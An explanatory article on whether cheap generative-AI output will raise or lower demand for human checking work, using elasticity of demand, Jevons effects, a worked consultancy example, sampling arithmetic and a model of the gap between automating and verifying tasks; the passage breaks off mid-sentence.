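# Will Cheap AI Output Raise or Lower Demand for Human Verification Work?

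## What verification work is and why its future is disputed

Verification work is done by people, paid or unpaid, who check, audit or correct output that someone or something else produced. Editors, accountants and code reviewers do it for a living, and most office workers do some of it. Generative AI has made drafts, program code, translations and analyses cheap to produce, but someone or something must still decide whether they are right. Economists, computer scientists and checkers themselves disagree about whether this raises or lowers demand for human checkers, and whether they can keep up with the volume.

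In engineering, "verification" has a narrower meaning. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as confirmation by objective evidence that something meets specified requirements. Much everyday checking has no written specification. For example, a manager who reads a draft letter to a grieving customer checks its tone as well as its facts.

Verification work comes in three kinds. One is checking an output before using it. For example, a shop owner asks a chatbot to answer a complaint, then checks that the reply states the refund terms correctly before sending it.

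Another is auditing a sample afterwards. A company pays ten thousand invoices, and an accountant later checks two hundred of them against the orders and delivery notes. *AS 2315*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to less than 100 per cent of the items in order to evaluate some characteristic of the whole. The accountant learns roughly how often the company makes mistakes, but any wrong payments have already gone out.

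The remaining kind is correcting errors, which can take far longer than finding them. InternetUA's *Прибиральники ШІ-сміття* (2026), retelling a Guardian report, describes a client who brought the freelance editor Nathan McConnell about a hundred AI-generated pictures of human-like animals for a tarot deck. Some had extra fingers or two left feet. The faults were obvious, but each card took McConnell two to three hours to repair. At that rate, the whole deck would take 200 hours or more.

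People do much of this work without being paid specifically for it. Willison (2025) reproduced a definition of "workslop" as AI-generated material that looks finished but lacks the substance to advance a task. The colleague who receives it has to interpret, correct or redo it, and that time counts as part of an ordinary working day.

### Producing an output and judging it

Most measures of how AI affects jobs rate whether a machine can do a given task. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) instead classifies tasks by the function the person performs. Execution is producing a first-pass output, such as writing code, drafting a report or entering data. Evaluation is judging whether an output is correct and fit for use. One occupation can contain both; for example, a lawyer may draft one contract and review a colleague's. Gan scored all 19,265 task statements in O\*NET, the US database of occupations,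 by how far each consists of execution. On a random sample of 200 tasks, the scores correlated well (0.81) with the average of four human coders, which suggests the distinction is usable, but the coders disagreed substantially among themselves, so it is unclear in borderline cases.

*Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) divides judging further, into two services that an academic journal sells as one. Technical validation means checking whether a paper meets a stated standard of correctness or reproducibility, which AI increasingly does at scale. Editorial endorsement means judging whether the paper is original and matters. Bichler and Gopal do not assume that people are better than AI at endorsement. In their account, journals are distinctive because their judges are accountable and apply criteria that a scholarly community governs. Gan makes a related assumption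 that some part of evaluation will stay human however capable AI becomes, because people cannot fully delegate certification and liability. This is an assumption, not a finding, and much of the dispute is about whether it will hold.

### Coal, prices and complements

People who argue that cheap AI output will create work often cite *The Coal Question*, an 1865 book by the English economist William Stanley Jevons. Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would increase Britain's coal use. Many people at the time expected them to make the country's coal last, which he called "wholly a confusion of ideas". If a blast furnace needs less coal to make the same amount of iron, he reasoned, profits rise and attract new investment, the price of iron falls and buyers want more, until the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. Jevons reported that in Scotland, coal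 used per ton of iron had fallen to less than a third of its former amount while total consumption had risen tenfold, which implies that iron output grew more than thirtyfold. A Jevons effect is a rise in the total use of a resource after people learn to use it more efficiently, because demand grows by more than the saving.

Jevons made an exception for household coal, about a third of consumption, where he accepted that savings would mostly stay in the ground for later generations. He extended the principle to labour, arguing that machinery throws people out of work "for the moment" but that cheaper products then increase employment. He believed that seamstresses had often gained from the sewing machine. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes called the argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014).

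Whether saving a resource leads to more total use of it depends largely on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each one per cent fall in price. Suppose a translation agency cuts the time it spends on each page by 10 per cent and lowers its price by the same percentage. If customers then order 20 per cent more pages, the elasticity is 2, and total hours rise by 8 per cent (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). If they order only 5 per cent more, the elasticity is 0.5, and total hours fall by 5.5 per cent.

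Recent writers have applied the Jevons paradox to professional work. Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, argues that AI will expand legal work and create new kinds of it. The economist Torsten Slok expects the same pattern in legal, consulting and financial services, but Fortune (2026), reporting his view, noted that the argument works only where a cheaper input creates new demand. That condition can be hard to meet. Newport, in *The Dark Side of the Jevons Paradox*, gives the example of a programmer who can now do the work of five. Customers would have to want five times as much software for programmers as a group to keep their hours.

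AI first made production cheaper, and more production brings more checking only if checking is a complement to it. A complement is an input that people need more of when another input becomes cheaper and they use more of that, as cheap printers increased sales of paper. A substitute is an input that people need less of when another becomes cheaper, as cheap e-mail reduced the need for postage stamps. Steele and Cruz (2026) illustrate the difference in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* with an analyst and some software that together produce ten reports. The software then becomes twice as efficient. If the two are strong complements, output rises only to about 13.3 reports, because the analyst's hours limit it. If software can easily replace the analyst, output rises to about 14.8 even before the firm rearranges anything, and the firm has a reason to employ fewer analysts.

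AI could complement human checkers by producing drafts that a person must approve, or substitute for them by approving the drafts itself. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues more generally that cheap prediction raises the value of human judgement in some tasks and lowers it in others.

### Four expectations

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect checking to become the scarce input. Automating a task gets cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly if at all. So the gap between what machines can produce and what people can afford to check widens, and good checkers become more valuable. There are signs of this pressure. Bichler and Gopal cite a rise of about 42 per cent in submissions to the journal *Organization Science* after the release of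 ChatGPT. Guillaud (2026), in *Les nettoyeurs de résultats d'IA*, reports that listings on the jobs site Freelancer.com with phrases such as "AI error" or "AI hallucination" rose by 87 per cent between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760. The rise in listings is weaker evidence because it may partly reflect clients using a new name for an old kind of job.

Better AI may instead need less checking. A manager reads everything a new employee writes but very little from a trusted colleague of ten years, and people could likewise check AI less as its error rates fall. Some of the freelancers in InternetUA's account expect their clean-up work to end this way, but McConnell thinks AI will long need supervision by people who can spot what an untrained eye misses. The amount of checking seems to depend largely on how people use the better models. There will be fewer errors to find if people give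 them the same tasks as before, but each check may take more work if the tasks become longer and riskier. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first AI products to spread widely made things a person could verify in seconds, such as chat replies, images and short pieces of code.

Machines may also take over the checking. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, starts from a commercial model that TypeSafe AI built for fast, structured decisions such as scoring and verifying, and named after Jevons. Hill suggests that if such checks become cheap enough, a firm that used to sample 10 per cent of its transactions might evaluate all of them. Hill offers this as a hypothesis that would fail if, for example, a firm has little use for more checks or handling exceptions costs too much.

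More machine checking could either raise or lower the hours people spend checking. Suppose a firm has 10,000 transactions, and its staff used to check a sample of 1,000. If a machine now screens all 10,000 and refers 5 per cent to staff, they have 500 to check; if it refers 15 per cent, they have 1,500. Some evidence suggests that human checking can grow alongside machine checking. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied software projects that adopted an AI reviewer for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Human maintainers afterwards reviewed about 10 per cent more pull requests, with 14 per cent more comments on each. Submissions also rose, which may account for part of the increase.

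Some expect that people will use much of the output unchecked. Catalini and colleagues think that checking will be scarce and that competition will make it rational for individual firms to skip it. Programmers already face more code than they can audit, and often "the code ships anyway", as Murray puts it in *Seeing real value from AI*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review in open-source AI projects generally declined as traces of AI-written code became more common, and that the review rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower than for others. In Gan's example, machines can handle a fifth of the checking and staff have time for half of the rest, so 60 per cent of outputs get checked. If volume doubles and the staff does not grow, the figure drops to 40 per cent.

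These expectations are compatible, and a single company can provide evidence for several. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a firm that had told its developers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. That fits the view that better AI needs less checking, though a mistake leads to a reversal only if somebody notices it.

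### Hours, jobs, pay and adequacy

People who ask whether AI will "create demand for checkers" may have any of four questions in mind, and the answers can differ.

One question is how many hours people spend checking. At the same firm, pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level. If the shares above start from the same date, the number of human-reviewed changes rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level, even as the reviewed share fell. Hours probably rose by less, because most of the additional changes were approved without comment.

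More hours of checking can create new jobs, but they can also mean longer days or less time for other work. The number of developers acting as reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each carried about twice the load, and these reviewers were already developers.

Pay can fall even as the amount of work grows. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that good pay depends on scarcity rather than employment as such, so an occupation can lose its pay premium without losing workers. Guillaud describes a designer, Lisa, whose work shifted from creating logos and illustrations to repairing AI-made ones. She lost 60 to 70 per cent of her yearly income and has begun to turn down repair jobs. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, notes that clients offer low rates for the growing number of clean-up jobs.

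Verification is adequate when people and machines do enough checking for what is at stake. A drug dose, for example, needs more checking than a party invitation, which can go out unread. Adequacy depends partly on verification capacity, the amount of checking that the available qualified people can do in a period. A shortage may not show up in the number of completed checks. Gan finds that reviews at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, have kept up with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper. Over the same years, reviewers' stated confidence fell, and reviews have become shorter since 2022.

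Hours come first because the other three questions partly depend on them. Four factors determine hours. Output volume is the number of outputs produced in a period, checked or not. The checked share is the fraction of those outputs that a person or machine checks at all before use. The human share of checking is the fraction of the work on checked outputs that people do, with machines doing the rest. Time per check is the time a person would need to check one output in full.

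## How cheaper output changes the hours of checking needed

Multiplying the four factors gives the hours that people spend checking:

human checking hours = output volume × checked share × human share of checking × time per check

A hypothetical consultancy sells 1,000 market reports a month. An analyst drafts each report in two hours, and a colleague checks it in half an hour. Both earn $40 an hour, so a report costs $80 to draft and $20 to check, and competition holds the price at $100. People check every report without help from machines, so checking takes 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 hours a month, and drafting takes another 2,000.

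The equation holds by definition, whatever makes the factors change, so anyone who forecasts more or less checking must expect at least one factor to change. For small changes, the percentages roughly add up. If volume grows by 10 per cent and the checked share falls by 4 per cent, checking hours rise by about 6 per cent. Forecasting is difficult because the factors affect one another, mainly through the price.

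### When only drafting gets cheaper

Suppose AI cuts the cost of drafting to almost nothing, but each report still needs the same half-hour check by a person. The cost of a report falls to $20, and competition brings the price down from $100 to match. How many more reports customers buy depends on the price elasticity of demand. Elasticity describes small price changes, so its effect has to be compounded over a large one. A fall from $100 to $20 is equivalent to about 160 successive cuts of 1 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.5 throughout, each cut raises sales by about half a per cent, and together they raise sales, and therefore hours of checking, to about 2.2 times their original level. The exact multiplier is (old price ÷ new price) raised to the power of the elasticity, which gives the square root of five, or about 2.24.

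Checking hours also rise 2.24 times, from 500 to 1,118, because each report still gets half an hour of checking. As long as the other three factors hold, checking hours grow in proportion to volume, and volume grows at any elasticity above zero. Hours rise because checking is a complement to drafting. This is not a Jevons effect, since nobody has become more efficient at checking.

The consultancy's total labour, however, has fallen by about 55 per cent, from 2,500 hours a month to 1,118. At an elasticity of 1, customers would buy five times as many reports and spend the same $100,000 as before. All of that money would still pay for labour at $40 an hour, so the total would stay at 2,500 hours, all spent checking. Total labour grows only if the elasticity is above 1.

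The example leaves out several complications that change the numbers. If the consultancy keeps half of its savings as profit, the price falls only to $60, and at an elasticity of 0.5 volume rises by 29 per cent. If the AI costs $5 a draft and the elasticity is 1, total labour falls by a fifth, because a fifth of customers' spending goes to the AI supplier.

AI drafts may also take longer to check than a colleague's. If each one takes an hour, the price falls only to $40 and fewer reports sell than with the quicker check, but at an elasticity of 0.5 checking hours rise more, to 3.16 times their original level. There is a limit to how long checking can take. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) models supervising AI as a use of workers' own working time, so a tool can be worth using only if it produces more per hour of supervision than the worker could produce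 alone. At the consultancy, nobody would use AI drafts if checking and repairing one took more than the two and a half hours that a report takes without AI.

### When checking itself gets faster

Now suppose a better tool halves the time per check. Each report needs half as much checking, but it also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of them. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the price pays for checking. Cutting the time per check by 1 per cent lowers the price by 1 per cent times checking's share of it, and volume then rises by that amount times the elasticity. Human checking hours therefore rise only if

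elasticity × checking's share of the price > 1

Before AI, checking made up 20 per cent of the price, so a small cut in the time per check would have raised total checking hours only if the elasticity of demand exceeded 5. At an elasticity of 1.5, halving the time per check would have cut the price from $100 to $90 and raised sales by 17 per cent, but checking hours would have fallen by 41 per cent. Once drafting is nearly free, checking makes up almost the whole price, and the elasticity needs to exceed only about 1. Halving the time per check then cuts the price from $20 to $10. Checking hours fall from 2.24 to 1.58 times their pre-AI level if the elasticity is 0.5, but rise from 11.2 to 15.8 times that level if it is 1.5.

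| Elasticity | Reports a month once drafting is nearly free | Checking hours (originally 500) | Change in total labour | Checking hours after the time per check halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,236 | 1,118 | −55% | 791 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 2,500 | none | 2,500 |
| 1.5 | 11,180 | 5,590 | +124% | 7,906 |

The last row is the true Jevons case, in which more efficient checking leads people to spend more hours checking. Energy economists call this "backfire", and use "partial rebound" for cases where extra demand cancels only some of the saving. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, apply the distinction to Bitcoin mining. They show that replacing its wasted computation with useful computation can raise total electricity use if demand for the useful kind is elastic, and that the threshold shifts when electricity is only part of the cost, much as it does here for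 checking. For labour, as Steele and Cruz point out, elastic demand expands an occupation only if technology also cannot easily replace the human skill in it. In the identity, this means the human share of checking must not fall too far.

The consultancy could also reduce the human checking per report without speeding up the checks, either by checking every other report or by having a very cheap machine do half of each check. Either would also bring the price down to $10, and whether checking hours rise or fall would depend on the same condition. This assumes that customers value the reports as much as before, which is doubtful if they learn that nobody has read half of them.

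### Why the growth slows down

Because the price of a report includes $20 for the check, each halving of the drafting cost lowers the price by a smaller percentage. Halving the cost of a draft from $80 to $40 cuts the price by 40 per cent. Halving it from $5 to $2.50 cuts the price by 10 per cent, and from $1 to 50 cents by only about 2 per cent. Even if drafting were free, the price would fall only from $100 to $20, so at an elasticity of 0.5 volume could grow to at most 2.24 times its original level.

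A shortage of checkers would slow growth sooner. At an elasticity of 1.5, the consultancy needs 5,590 hours of checking, more than twice the hours its whole staff used to work, and analysts who draft well may not be qualified to check. If the shortage doubled checkers' pay to $80 an hour, the price would settle at $40 and checking hours would rise about fourfold instead of elevenfold. Catalini and colleagues argue that a similar limit applies to the whole economy, where machines may produce ever more but how much people can verify caps the value they get from it.

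Demand can also become saturated, and Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, studied how this happened in three American industries. Output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but Americans came to use a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the mills hired more people. In the twentieth century productivity kept rising, but employment fell. Weaving mills employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, and the steel workforce fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Trade accounts for some of the loss, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of it to technology and changing demand. He estimates that the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars.

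Bessen's explanation is that people have many possible uses for a product and value them differently. A first set of clothes is worth buying even if cloth is expensive, but curtains are worth buying only if it is cheap. At a high price most uses are not worth the money, so a price cut brings in many new ones, but at a low price people have already met most of their needs. If *F(p)* is the fraction of possible uses worth less than the price *p*, and *f(p)* is the density of uses worth exactly *p*, then people buy a fraction 1 − *F(p)* of the maximum, and the elasticity is *p* × *f(p)* ÷ (1 − *F(p)*). Bessen proves that for several common distributions, including the normal and lognormal, the elasticity is above 1 at high prices and below 1 at low ones.

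This makes a large difference for the consultancy. Suppose the possible uses of a report are spread evenly in value from nothing to $125. At $100, customers buy a fifth of the reports they could conceivably use, and the elasticity is 4. At $20, the elasticity is only 0.19 and sales are 4.2 times their original level, compared with 625 times if the elasticity had stayed at 4. As the price falls to $20, total labour first grows by 56 per cent, peaks at a price of $62.50, and ends 16 per cent below where it began. Checking hours end at 4.2 times their original level, and halving the time per check then reduces them to 2.3 times. A business that looks like an ideal Jevons case when AI arrives may therefore stop being one before drafting is free.

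Other economists have explained the loss of factory jobs by rising incomes, since richer households spend a smaller share of their money on necessities. Bessen objects that prices changed far more than incomes. Between 1810 and 2011, American income per head rose thirtyfold, while the inflation-adjusted price of cotton cloth fell about a thousandfold. Cotton consumption also began rising rapidly just after the power loom reached American mills, and steel consumption did the same after the Bessemer process arrived. Bessen's model fits the historical data closely, but he calls the elasticities "very rough", leaves out close substitutes, and assumes the shape of the distribution.

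Bessen also says there is no guarantee that AI will enter markets with similar demand. A market with large unmet needs could support growing employment for years, and AI may create products that nobody buys today. He notes that paralegal employment rose as the market for software that searches legal documents for evidence boomed. But if a machine takes over the whole job, demand for the product no longer creates demand for workers. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared largely because of automation. He limited his argument to the following ten or twenty years, partly because AI might later replace many more occupations completely.

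### What economists have measured

Applying these results to a real service, such as finished reports or legal advice, requires the elasticity of demand for that service, but the recent estimates mostly concern demand for AI itself. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) put the short-run elasticity for AI models just above 1, an estimate they call preliminary, and concluded that this leaves limited scope for Jevons effects. Part of their data came from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the same service, found demand inelastic overall, though some models became so cheap and fast that people used them for far more tasks and total use rose.

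The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) compared tasks that business customers gave to Anthropic's Claude models. Costlier tasks were more common, presumably because they were more valuable. After controlling for task characteristics, a 1 per cent higher cost was associated with 0.29 per cent less use. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) tried to measure how price affects the amount of computing developers use per request, but could not establish the direction of the effect. Depending on the method, a 1 per cent higher price was associated with anything from 0.12 per cent less computing per request to 0.19 per cent more. For cloud computing, Hull and Sattath cite an elasticity of 1.2 for 2013 and more recent estimates mostly between about 0.5 and 0.9.

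Low figures like these are weak evidence about demand for reports. If an AI draft costs $1 and the check $20, the AI accounts for under 5 per cent of the report's price. Even if demand for reports had an elasticity of 2, halving the price of the AI would raise the number of drafts by only about 5 per cent, so demand for AI would look very inelastic even though demand for reports was elastic.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT use with job postings on the freelance marketplace Upwork. Between early 2023 and early 2025, postings for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of postings overall. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 fit a pattern of substitution, in which the share of postings falls for work that people often do with ChatGPT and rises for other work. Quality-assurance testing, which is a kind of checking, gained 0.58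 percentage points in share of postings between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, one of the largest increases.

These figures do not give an elasticity either, because postings cover only the work that clients buy from freelancers. A shop owner who used to buy two product descriptions a month and now generates fifty with ChatGPT disappears from the data, despite having more to check. The checking has become unpaid work inside the owner's business.

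Many economic models would not pick up such effects, since they leave demand out. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that demand is missing from all the approaches it discusses that start from a production function, an equation relating output to labour and machines. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) includes demand in a simulated labour market with both human and AI workers. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, mostly because firms hire fewer people. It rises by 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and by 0.3 at 8. Unemployment rises at 1.5, even though total labour more than doubles at that elasticity in the example above, because AI workers in the simulation can also fill the new positions, while the consultancy has to give all of the additional checking to people.

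The University of Chicago economist Alex Imas wants a "Manhattan Project" to gather economic data closer to real time, according to The Argument. For now, forecasts of whether the elasticity for a particular service is above or below 1 are mostly guesses.

### Tasks that disappear and tasks that are new

The consultancy's analysts lost one task, drafting, and did more of another they already had. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, offer a more general model in which production consists of many tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines (the "displacement effect"). It also makes production cheaper, and the resulting growth can raise demand for labour in the tasks that people still do. Separately, new tasks appear in which people have an advantage over machines, and in their model this "reinstatement effect" always raises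 demand for labour. Using data on US industries, they attribute the slower employment growth of the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

Checking AI output can belong to either of the last two categories. If a colleague already checked every report, as at the consultancy, additional checking comes from selling more reports. If AI drafts cite market studies that do not exist, somebody has to look up every reference, which was hardly necessary when the analyst worked directly from the studies. That is closer to a new task, and it raises the time per check even if the consultancy sells no more reports. Only the first kind of work depends on elasticity.

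Displacement should be greatest in jobs that consist mostly of drafting. In Gan's model, which holds output fixed, if people must keep half of the judging in every occupation, a 10 per cent fall in the human labour needed for first drafts cuts total labour by 7.5 per cent in an occupation that is 60 per cent drafting and by 5.7 per cent in one that is 40 per cent drafting. Gan found slower employment growth in office occupations with more drafting, but the gap has existed in every period since 2012 and shows no break after 2022, so it is not evidence that AI had an effect.

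### Which factor each view expects to move

Catalini and colleagues expect output to grow quickly while the time per check hardly falls. Checking hours would then have to grow as fast as output to keep the checked share steady. They expect the share to fall because there are too few qualified people to do that much checking. If the consultancy sells 2,236 reports and still has only 500 hours for checking, it can check 45 per cent of them.

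People who think better AI will need less checking expect the checked share or the time per check to fall because there are fewer mistakes to find. Either would have to fall a long way to return total hours to their starting level, because less checking also makes reports cheaper, which increases sales. At an elasticity of 0.5, the consultancy would have to cut checking per report by four-fifths, from thirty minutes to six, to return to 500 hours in total, and it would then sell 5,000 reports at $4 each. The necessary cut is almost the same with the saturating demand curve. At an elasticity of 1 or more, no cut would be enough unless it eliminated human checks entirely.

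Those who expect machines to do the checking expect humans to do a smaller share of it, perhaps while a larger share of output is checked. The effect on human hours depends on how far the human share can fall. Gan assumes it has a floor. If that floor is one half and the machines' half costs almost nothing, the consultancy would still need 1.58 times its original hours of human checking at an elasticity of 0.5. If there is no floor, human checking can disappear no matter how elastic demand is.

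The time per check could also rise because firms want more careful checks. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, describes a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which the quality of every task is multiplied together to give the quality of the product, so one bad step can ruin the whole. When a machine takes over a task, the worker can spend the saved time on the remaining tasks. For a job with two equally important tasks, drafting and checking, the model implies that the product improves if the machine's draft is more than half as good as the worker's. If the consultancy used all the time it saved on drafting for more thorough checks, checking hours would rise fivefold without any additional sales. Customers would have to keep paying $100 for the better reports.

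Finally, firms may choose to check a smaller share of output because a check costs more than they think it is worth. Volume can also rise for reasons other than price, as it did at the software firm whose managers told developers to double their output.

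## When it pays to check and when output goes unchecked

A check is worth paying for if it can be expected to prevent more loss than it costs. For a buyer deciding whether to check an output before using it, the rule is

probability of an error × loss from an error × chance of catching it > cost of the check

Suppose a wrong market report costs its buyer $400 and a check catches 80 per cent of errors. Each check costs $10, as it did at the consultancy after the time per check halved. If 5 per cent of reports are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.05 × $400 × 0.8 = $16, so it pays. If a better model cuts the error rate to 2 per cent, the same check saves only $6.40, and the buyer should stop checking. The break-even error rate is about 3.1 per cent.

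More errors can get through after the model improves if the buyer stops checking. At the 5 per cent error rate, 50 of every 1,000 reports are wrong, checkers catch 40, and 10 do damage. At 2 per cent with no checks, only 20 reports are wrong, but all 20 do damage. The buyer's total cost still falls, from $14 a report for checks and remaining errors to $8 for unchecked errors.

Checking rarely stops all at once, because mistakes cost more in some outputs than in others. At a 5 per cent error rate, the $10 check pays for any report on which a mistake would cost more than $250. At 2 per cent, the threshold is $625. If people respond to the better model by giving it riskier work, where a mistake costs $1,000, the check is again worth $16. A buyer who catches an error must also pay to fix it. If correcting a report costs $150, catching a $400 mistake saves only $250, and at a 5 per cent error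 rate the check just breaks even.

People may also stop checking because errors have become harder to find. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, applies a similar rule to evaluators who try to tell careful human work from cheap AI output, and argues that they give up as the two become harder to tell apart. If more polished drafts cut the chance of catching an error from 80 to 40 per cent, a check at the 5 per cent error rate is worth only $8. The buyer stops checking although the reports are no better, and loses $20 a report to errors instead of $4. Cao cites an examination that found fabricated citations in at least 50 of 300 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2026. Three to five reviewers had read each of those 50 papers without noticing the fabrications. Reviewers could in principle look up every reference, but Cao considers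 that infeasible at the volume they face.

Cao expects the problem to reinforce itself. Suppose careful work is worth $100, careless work is worth $20, and half the work on the market is careful. Buyers who cannot tell the difference will pay $60 for either, so anyone who needs $70 to do careful work leaves, and average quality falls. Cao argues that inspection eventually becomes even less worthwhile because there is so little good work left to find. That makes sense for a buyer searching for good work, but a buyer trying to catch mistakes gains more from each check as the error rate rises, which could lead buyers to start checking again.

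### Checking everything or checking a sample

A buyer needs some idea of the error rate to apply the rule, and estimating it takes some checking. The consultancy can do this by checking a random sample of reports, which takes barely more hours as volume grows, whereas the hours needed to check every report grow in proportion to volume.

Suppose 1 per cent of the reports in a large batch are wrong. The chance that 299 randomly chosen reports are all correct is 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5 per cent. A firm that finds no errors in 299 reports can therefore rule out an error rate of 1 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence. This calculation does not depend on the size of the batch, so at a quarter of an hour each, the checks take about 75 hours whether the batch contains 10,000 reports or 10 million. Checking every report would take 2,500 hours for the smaller batch and 2.5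 million for the larger.

These figures assume that a check finds every error. If it misses one in five, the consultancy needs 373 clean reports. Even with that miss rate, 119 clean reports, or about 30 hours of work, would be enough to show that the error rate is below the break-even point of 3.1 per cent. The consultancy could then justify leaving a million reports unchecked, as long as nothing about them changed.

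Ruling out rarer errors requires much larger samples, roughly three divided by the error rate. For an error rate of one in a million, that means finding no errors in about three million reports, which would take 750,000 hours to check.

Random sampling works badly when errors come in clusters. Suppose an AI misreads Brazil's currency and gets all 500 reports on Brazil wrong in a batch of 100,000. The overall error rate is only 0.5 per cent, and a random sample of 299 has a 22 per cent chance of containing none of the bad reports. Even a correct estimate of the overall rate would not show that customers interested in Brazil receive only wrong reports. The firm could sample each country separately, but 299 checks for each of 40 countries comes to 11,960.

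The error rate may also change when the supplier updates the model or customers start asking about new industries, so a sample shows the rate only for the batch it came from. The firm has to sample again after each change it knows about, and at regular intervals to catch changes it doesn't know about.

Even a very low rate of catastrophic errors can be too high. An error that happens once in a million outputs and costs $100 million adds $100 to the expected cost of every output. Finding no errors in a sample of 299 outputs is almost no evidence that such errors are absent. By the buyer's rule, a check with an 80 per cent chance of catching the error is worth $80 per output, so it pays to check every output if each check costs less than that.

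Sampling also requires someone who can tell whether the sampled output is right, and sometimes no one can yet. For example, a company can't fully verify a forecast of next year's sales until that year ends.

### The gap between automating and checking

This kind of delay is central to the model that Catalini and colleagues published in February 2026. Every task in the model has two costs:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × accumulated knowledge)

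cost to verify = checker's wage × feedback delay ÷ checker's experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether an output was good. It is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for a venture capital investment. A firm automates a task if doing so costs less than the human wage. It can afford to verify the result if verification costs less than its verification budget, which is the most it is willing to pay for verification.

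These two tests divide work into four zones. The numbers in the table are an invented example of how 100 tasks might fall.

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: 25 tasks | Runaway risk zone: 45 tasks |
| Costly to automate | Human artisan zone: 15 tasks | Pure tacit zone: 15 tasks |

Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. In the example, it is 70 − 40 = 30 percentage points. They acknowledge that the gap is an imperfect measure of danger, because it also subtracts tasks that people can verify but machines cannot yet do. This is why the gap is only 30 points even though the runaway risk zone contains 45 tasks.

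As computing gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row of the table to the top. According to the paper, mathematical proofs and protein structures can be safe to automate because people can check the answer without knowing how the machine found it. Corporate strategy is too expensive to audit, since a bad strategy can look successful for years. The paper also predicts that tasks will move from left to right as AI takes over the junior work that would have given future checkers experience.

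### How far biology limits checking

The prediction that the gap will widen depends on the cost of human checking staying high. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the research, describes the time a person needs to check AI's work as "fixed by biology". The paper itself makes the weaker claim that human time and experience limit how much people can verify.

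None of the three quantities in the paper's formula is a biological constant, although biology does limit how fast people read and how many hours they can concentrate. Wages depend on the labour market, experience depends on training, and technology can shorten the feedback delay. A programmer who runs an automatic test may learn within seconds about a fault that would otherwise have appeared months later. Catalini and colleagues allow for such changes, and discuss tools that condense an AI system's behaviour into signals an expert can follow, simulated practice for checkers, and tamper-evident records of how a machine produced its output.

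Biology therefore limits the hours people can spend checking much more firmly than it limits how much they can check in an hour. If output grows tenfold and better tools let each checker handle ten times as much, the checked share can stay the same. The gap widens if checkers' productivity grows more slowly than output. The model assumes this slower growth, without measurements of either rate.

The formula also bases the cost of verification on the delay before the outcome is known, not on working time. If the same expert spends an hour reading each of two forecasts, one that resolves in a day and one that resolves in a year, the second costs 365 times as much to verify. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that the expert is responsible for the outcome throughout the delay. That is a sensible way to price risk, but it means that verification can become more expensive without anyone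 spending more hours on it.

It is also unclear whether experience makes verification cheaper. If wages are fixed, a checker with twice the experience verifies an output at half the cost. In an extension of the model, pay rises faster than experience. If doubling a checker's experience tripled the wage, for example, verification would cost 50 per cent more. The paper does not estimate which wage assumption is more realistic.

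The assumption that limits on human checking will persist seems most convincing for work whose faults take years to appear, and much less convincing where a test or a quick search can reveal errors.

### When someone else bears the loss

The buyer's rule gives the right answer for everyone only if whoever decides whether to check bears the whole loss. Suppose a mistake still costs $400, but the firm using the report bears only $100 and outsiders, such as its customers, bear the rest. At a 5 per cent error rate, the $10 check is worth only $4 to the firm, so the firm skips it. This saves the firm a net $6 per report but costs outsiders $12. A competitor that kept checking would have to charge more, and customers who could not tell checked reports from unchecked ones might well choose the cheaper ones.

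Catalini and colleagues call harm of this kind a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the output looks useful until the hidden fault appears. In their model it equals

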